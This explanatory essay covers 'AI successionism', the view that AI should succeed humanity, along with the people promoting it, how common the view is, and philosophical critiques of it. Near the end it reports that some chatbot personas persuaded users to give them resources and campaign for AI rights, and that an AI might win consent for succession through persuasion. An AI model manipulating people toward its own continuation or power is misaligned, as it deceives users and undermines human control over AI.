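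One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, openly disagreed with the theme. He told the audience he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella called him brave for coming and said Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him.

In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, why shouldn't people let it? The audience applauded loudly. The comparison assumes that AI can be conscious, which Johnson had treated in San Francisco as an unsolved problem. It also suggests that experience can pass from one mind to another, but a person who dies does not go on having experiences just because another mind has better ones.

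Samuel's most striking material comes from drinks on a hotel balcony after the symposium, attended by Faggella and a couple of dozen guests. Some disliked the label "AI successionist". Transhumanists in the group hoped to preserve a version of humanity, while others wanted descendants that left humanity behind altogether. A biologist proposed asking AI to work out how best to merge with people and then taking it "off the leash", and accepted that only a select group of humans would make it through.

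A researcher from one of the major AI companies went further and said that it would be all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that AI systems have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he told Samuel, "I'm okay with it." The argument is weak, because a library also preserves human writing, and few people would find a surviving library much consolation for the death of everyone who could read it. The remark matters more as evidence, since someone helping to build advanced AI told a journalist that he accepts human extinction. Samuel had agreed not to name him, so readers cannot tell whether he designs models or does work far removed from the important decisions.

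She also argued that successionists are building "real political power", but her evidence for this is weaker. Much of it concerns effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in the company of its founder, Guillaume Verdon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, boasted to Verdon in a post that "you cannot outaccelerate me". These examples show enthusiasm for building AI quickly. A person can want that because they expect AI to make people rich and healthy, without sharing Verdon's indifference to whether the future is biological.

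In June 2026 Samuel went on Vox's podcast *The Gray Area with Sean Illing* to discuss her article. They talked more about how the idea borrows from older religious hopes of salvation and transcendence, and why worshipping AI is dangerous, than about who had attended.

Others also summarized Samuel's article. *Could AI Succeed Humanity?*, a summary on the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, misdated the New York meeting to September 2023, almost two years before the San Francisco one. Samuel had written only "last September", so someone probably guessed the year.

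By September 2026, coverage had widened to Silicon Valley as a whole. Webb Wright's history for Gizmodo, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (2026), began with Hans Moravec announcing in 1987 that "this is the end". Wright suggested that the dream of machine descendants is one reason people keep building something they think could kill everyone. Moravec fits the title, but the living tycoons in the article mostly don't. Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Musk may be reckless, but the views Wright reports are not plans for humanity to step aside. Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, but he said yes. Andreessen wants humanity to master the cosmos, and Musk wants to settle other planets so that a single disaster cannot wipe people out.

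### How common is the view?

Price described successionism in the Journal as "a niche position in the AI world" that "includes influential believers". Samuel wrote that it is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Their descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Price was mainly judging how many people hold the view, while Samuel was judging who holds it.

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but does not speak for it, told Price that the believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". He also said he had constantly heard such sentiments at AI researchers' dinners and parties, including the complaint that having children makes people too committed to the human species. Both observations can be true, because a small group can easily dominate talk at parties, particularly with such a shocking idea. A journalist who goes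 to the parties may therefore overestimate the number of believers.

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the subcultures of San Francisco's AI industry, gave a similar account in a June 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026). She listed the wish to build a worthy successor among the motives of people developing frontier AI, along with hope for humanity, a belief that nobody can stop the technology, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass".

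After three weeks in the city, Teslo (2026) wrote in *Handing over humanity* that successionism did not seem popular or common, although she had overheard people say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Her main example of a believer was Davis, who has since written an essay describing humans as "an intermediary step", like the small program that starts up a computer.

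Teslo found that a milder view, known as handover, was common. In this view, humanity survives but lets a benevolent AI direct its future. A man building AI at one of the big labs told her casually that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other once superintelligence arrived. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The figure is her own estimate, not a poll result. Successionism looks widespread if the term includes everyone who would let AI take charge, but rare if it includes only people at peace with human extinction.

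The philosopher Émile Torres thinks Samuel's definition is too narrow, and complains in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label draws attention to people who want to build a replacement from scratch and away from the many more who want to turn themselves into digital posthumans. Altman, for example, does not seem to be a successionist, but has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Samuel did report on transhumanists in New York, but distinguished them from successionists. A count that included transhumanists would be higher, but it would group people who want humanity to end with people who want to live forever.

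No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would accept being replaced. The nearest ones ask what researchers fear. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as their biggest worry, and the subject did not make the top ten concerns. Researchers who put another worry first may think extinction is unlikely or less urgent, and perhaps only a few would not mind it, but the survey does not distinguish between these groups.

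Better evidence about the general public supports what Faggella told Carson. In the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A worthy successor would by definition not be under human control. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the utopias that Silicon Valley imagines, they did not find them desirable.

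Guest lists are a poor substitute for a survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer for the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was in the 40–60% band. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered nearly the same question, and their median was 5%. Part of the gap comes from slightly different wording and two years of AI progress, and part from worried people going to events about AI risk. Faggella also chose whom to invite to his symposia, which filtered the audience further.

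People also had reasons other than agreement for accepting his invitation. Carson came to object, Samuel came to report, and the lab employees may have come out of conviction, curiosity or a wish to meet people. The guests who went on to the hotel balcony are even less representative, since people who enjoyed the talks were probably more likely to stay for drinks. The researcher who told Samuel he was okay with extinction proves that at least one person at a major AI company holds that view. To learn how common it is, somebody would have to ask his colleagues who did not attend.

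## What critics and AI safety commentators said about succession

Hardly anyone published a direct response to the San Francisco symposium. The main exception, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), mentioned it a month later as one example of a much bigger movement. Most other critics wrote about succession in general or about the later New York meeting, so their arguments apply more to the idea behind the three talks than to their details.

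Torres compares successionists with twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted some groups of humans to dominate the rest, and argues that successionists go further because they want a new digital species to take over from biological beings and dominate everyone. A successionist can answer that eugenics was evil mainly because governments sterilised and killed people against their will, whereas Faggella wants treaties and a slow, peaceful exit for humanity. That is a fair reply to the charge of cruelty, but eugenicists also ranked lives by ability to decide who should inherit the future, and Faggella does much the same when he derives moral value from capability.

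### Value without a cosmic purpose

In a feature for Vox, Sigal Samuel challenges six assumptions behind successionism, from a purpose built into the universe to a duty to maximise it. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, rejects all six.

Few successionists need the whole list, though. Effective accelerationists rely heavily on the idea of a purpose, since they think the laws of physics point towards ever more intelligence. Ginevra Davis needs the duty to maximise but could drop the idea of a purpose, because a hedonic utilitarian wants as much good experience as possible whatever the universe is for.

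David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moralists move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how, and the argument from cosmic purpose has the same problem. Even if physics favours systems that use more and more energy, that doesn't show we ought to create them. A wildfire also uses a great deal of energy, and that is no reason to start one. Successionists can fairly reply that humanists have the same problem, since no fact of biology proves that humans ought to continue. But that only makes the two sides even, and successionists would still have to argue for their values like everyone else instead of deriving them from physics.

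The duty to maximise is harder to dismiss, but it has a well-known problem. A surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and sharing out the organs, yet most of us think the surgeon must not do it. Similarly, even if a galaxy of happier minds would be better than a human one, it wouldn't follow that anyone may sacrifice humanity to get it. Faggella has a decent answer, since he imagines humanity fading out peacefully. If people freely chose to have no more children, nobody would be sacrificed as the visitor was, but his case would then depend on consent, which almost nobody has given.

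Larry Page's complaint that Elon Musk was a "speciesist" implies that loyalty to humans is a prejudice like racism. The British philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge of speciesism in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but pointed out that nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view, and that humans are important to humans. He also rejected the comparison with racism. Racists usually feel they have to justify their preference with claims about the other group, which are false, whereas people ordinarily accept "she's a human being" as a reason in itself.

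Williams then imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who study us and conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He asked any human tempted to agree with them, "Which side are you on?" Williams needs loyalty only to justify a refusal to disappear, though a nationalist could ask the same question and loyalty has excused plenty of crimes. Someone can defend humanity's survival and still oppose cruelty to animals, or to machines that can feel.

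Samuel also discussed with Richard Sutton whether the less intelligent should yield to the more intelligent. Nobody accepts that rule among people. A mathematician has no claim on the house of a neighbour with dementia, and most of us think the neighbour's condition calls for extra protection. Sutton could say that the gap between humans and a superintelligence will be far wider than any gap among humans, but he would still need to explain why a wide enough gap gives the weaker party a duty to get out of the way when it would otherwise be owed protection.

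In *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Sutton offers the consolation that "the light of humanity" can go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio responded that Sutton and Page are "playing dice". The phrase fits because nobody knows whether a machine would carry on anything Sutton would recognise as that light.

Faggella argues by analogy that AGI will reach goods beyond ours, just as we reach goods beyond a horseshoe crab's. A crab can't conceive of music or astronomy, so there may well be goods that we can't conceive of. Like his comparison with fish and amino acids, this is a good reason for humility, but it gives the crab no reason to make way for us. Horseshoe crabs get nothing from music, and people draw their blood to test vaccines for bacterial toxins. The crabs are also still here after more than 400 million years, and humans reached all their higher goods without replacing them, so the analogy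 supports coexistence at least as well as it supports succession.

Faggella could answer that humans, unlike crabs, can weigh reasons, so they might recognise a greater good and make room for it. People sometimes give up a lot for strangers, but they do it for things they understand, like a child's life or a country's freedom. The goods in Faggella's argument are by definition ones we can't understand.

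Samuel holds that value is always value *to* someone, and that we are valuable to us. She concedes to successionists that people won't look the same in a thousand or a million years. She thinks classical humanism has no good way to decide which technological changes to embrace and which to refuse, so she sketches a new humanism to do this. She is right about the gap, since anyone who accepts vaccines and pacemakers, and perhaps gene therapy, needs some account of where improving people ends and replacing them begins. Her principle about value won't settle this on its own, because an AI that could feel would also count as someone.

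### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why people adopt successionism, leaving aside whether it is true. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicting beliefs also create a kind of error, which people feel as cognitive dissonance, and ideas that relieve it tend to spread whether or not they are true.

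Kulveit argues that people who build AI while believing it might kill everyone feel acute distress, because almost nobody wants to see themselves as a villain. He identifies four other sources of distress: grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, fear of being on the wrong side of history, and a clash between warnings about AI and the habit of assuming that progress is good. In his account, the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir eases all of these. The belief draws on existing ideas, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the picture of AIs as our children, and talk of inevitable progress. He expects AI chatbots to spread softer versions of it, since a chatbot persona that convinces people it deserves moral concern is more likely to survive.

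Successionism could still be true even if people believe it because it is comforting. But the theory, if correct, would weaken one kind of evidence for it. If the belief would spread among AI researchers whether or not it were true, the fact that some clever researchers hold it gives no one else a reason to believe it, though their arguments still need answers.

Kulveit's theory also fits Faggella rather badly. Faggella dates his campaign to 2013, long before most people in the field were distressed about AGI, and he wants companies to slow down. His warning that the current race will probably produce an unworthy successor is unlikely to make AI engineers feel heroic. The theory works better for people who picked up the idea recently and use it to feel at ease with their jobs. One reader doubted even that, suggesting that most successionists assume progress is good and never feel the fear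 or sadness.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, saw *The Memetics of AI Successionism* as an escalation in what commenters on the essay call memetic warfare between AI safety and accelerationism. One objection in the comments was that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. That seems right, since fear of catastrophe can also give a person a mission, a community and a heroic role. Kulveit replied that he has overlapping concerns about the spread of "doom" and has notes on it.

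He does think that successionism is false and dangerous, and gives his reasons in an appendix. The best is that humans are nowhere near as wise as they could become, individually or together, so they should improve themselves first and decide about a handover afterwards. Waiting does little harm if a worthy successor would still be worth having in a thousand years. A reader who favours a union of humans and AI answered that this is unrealistic, because AI improves far faster than human biology or institutions like the United Nations. That is a good reason to doubt that people will get the time, but not that they should want it.

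Kulveit also accuses successionists of switching between the modest claim that some form of succession might be desirable one day and the bold claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good. This criticism applies to effective accelerationists, who trust an unguided process, but mostly not to Faggella, who denies the bold claim. He has defenders on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, for roughly this reason. They read his "Worthy Successor" series as an inquiry into what kind of process should shape the future, one that doesn't assume AI will replace people, and they worry that refusing to consider the question could leave huge numbers of AI systems suffering under human control.

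The worry that machines can suffer deserves an answer, but people could address it without being replaced, either by no longer making such machines or by protecting them.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit replies separately to Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable. He admits that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now, but says determinists ignore the possibility that it could become one. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people building technology that takes power away from humans. He doesn't show that the first group will win, but Sutton's conclusion is premature if that group has a chance.

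### Torres and the wider charge of extinction

Émile Torres thinks the debate is framed too narrowly. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of Silicon Valley ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. Torres argues that the label "successionism" leaves out most people in this cluster because they want to become the posthumans themselves, not to see AI displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

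Torres breaks pro-extinctionism into two steps. The first is to create or become a new posthuman species, and the second is to let it replace humanity. A person who accepts the first and rejects the second holds the "coexistence view", while one who accepts both holds the "replacement view". Some writers are worried about another outcome, in which humans survive but lose control, so it helps to set the possibilities out together:

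| Future | Biological humans | Name for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI built from scratch takes over | Die out | AI successionism, one kind of pro-extinctionism |
| People turn themselves into digital posthumans, who take over | Die out | Pro-extinctionism without AI successionism |
| Posthumans and ordinary humans share the world | Carry on | Coexistence view |
| A benevolent AI governs | Carry on without power | Disempowerment, or handover |

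Torres considers coexistence totally implausible. Ordinary humans would soon be gone, on this view, because they would be useless to posthumans while using up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes. This worry is serious and doesn't depend on malice, but Torres assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful to them. People spend a lot of money keeping pandas alive, and posthumans who used to be human might have parents and friends who stayed human. But people have also wiped out many species without meaning to. Torres shows that coexistence would be precarious, not that it is impossible.

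The people on Torres's list would object to being there. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, and that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Eliezer Yudkowsky has wondered aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways", but has spent much of his life trying to stop AI from killing everyone. Torres may be right that their hopes would end in extinction, but a person who mistakenly expects humans and posthumans to live together isn't in favour of extinction.

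The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who regards extinction as the default result of building superintelligence soon, wrote an essay on successionists that Torres counts among the pieces using the narrower label. Replying to Häggström, Torres denied calling Sam Altman a pro-extinctionist merely because Altman had signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading. Torres separates "digital eugenics", the view that AI should replace humanity, from "digital eschatology", the expectation that digital beings will dominate the future, but adds that the two are more or less indistinguishable in practice. The distinction matters more than Torres suggests, because many people who expect digital beings to dominate are trying to prevent it.

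Commentators also disagree about whether people who upload themselves would survive. If they wouldn't, the transhumanist route is replacement after all. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a very expensive form of suicide, and Torres agrees because software can be copied. Torres argues that if one copy of you were in France and another in China, you would be in two places at once, which makes no sense, so neither copy can be you. The argument shows that two copies can't both be the same person, but it leaves open what happens when there is only one. The philosopher Derek Parfit also argued that strict identity may not be what matters in survival, and a transhumanist could be satisfied with preserving whatever does.

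One of Musk's posts is hard to classify. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the program that starts a computer, and Davis also compared humans to one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk is ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI read it the same way. This is the natural reading, since a bootloader isn't needed once the computer is running. But Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards, and that reading seems inconsistent with his plans for other planets.

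### Whether humans should stay in control

The journalist Jasmine Sun is less worried about labels than about what happens when people who disagree this deeply try to make policy. She told Qureshi about a man at a conference workshop who said that everyone there was anxious about humans after AGI, while he was more anxious that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might be "still running the show". Another influential figure suggested on a walk that people without jobs might be happy in headsets that showed them perfectly personalised AI content. When she questioned this, he admitted he was much more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year.

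Sun calls such views "successionist-lite". She doesn't think most people at the AI companies hold them, but she finds it very hard to make progress on safety policy if prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control of their governments. She thinks so few people can build frontier AI that their private beliefs have an outsized effect on everyone else.

She is right about the long term, but the disagreement may do less damage to policy in the near term. Someone who wants a worthy successor has good reason to support testing, inspections and a slower race, because an untested AI might be unworthy. Faggella supports such measures. The conflict becomes unavoidable when a law would keep AI under human command permanently, because successionists want that command to end.

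Safety advocates disagree about the long term. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He wants scientists to have enough time to solve alignment first. He promotes "AI 2040", a scenario that Torres describes as ending with people willingly handing all power to virtuous AIs. Some readers were shocked that AI safety people preferred this to ordinary human progress. Others see rule by AI more as a fallback than a preference. The lab employee who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to it added that it was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

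Torres also raises the problem of consent, asserting that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose letting a superintelligence take over and asking how a peaceful transition could happen against their wishes. The American surveys also suggest broad opposition, though they cover only one country. Successionists can reply that people will change their minds once they see what AI offers, but Kulveit gives a good reason to distrust such agreement. Some personas of ChatGPT's 4o model had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though there was no sign that the model had made progress in moral philosophy. A future AI might therefore win a referendum on succession through skill at persuasion rather than worthiness.

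### A former believer

The AI commentator Shapiro (2026) used to believe the view stated in the title of *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, but now rejects it. He still finds the arguments for it compelling, and thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the people who make them as deranged. He argues that no law of physics makes the human body the peak of intelligence, that people have been building machines that beat them at particular tasks for generations, and that nothing prevents machines from eventually designing and maintaining each other. He expects machines to surpass us in nearly every ability that matters, because people always want something better than what they have. But he thinks whether machines *will* replace us is a separate question, and whether they *should* is another.

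Shapiro doubts that they will, partly because of incentives. He argues that humans are self-centred and want to survive, so there is no money in building their replacement: "No AI God will get investors." This is his weakest argument, because a company could raise money for a replacement without advertising it as one. Investors already pay for systems that do people's work, and a long series of profitable decisions could leave humans with very little to decide. Shapiro considers this possibility himself, describing people who delegate a bit more each year and add implants until they are no longer recognisably human, but says only that he isn't convinced.

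His reply to those who assume that people will want to leave their bodies behind is stronger. He thinks some will, but others might keep their human form and use superintelligence to become "hyper-human", as healthy and beautiful as living gods. He suspects that being human is a fairly stable state, which people would tend to return to even if they could become something else. This is a guess, as is the successionists' opposite prediction, which they rarely defend.

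Shapiro asks who says machines should replace us, and by what standard. He thinks Faggella's view requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and detects misanthropy behind it. This is unfair to Faggella, who in New York compared humanity to a torch carrying the most precious thing in the universe. Faggella need only claim that something else could carry it further. Shapiro's objection to that claim doesn't depend on misanthropy, though. Even if a machine were superior by some agreed standard, he sees no reason why it should therefore take over the cosmos, and calls the inference a "non sequitur from hell".
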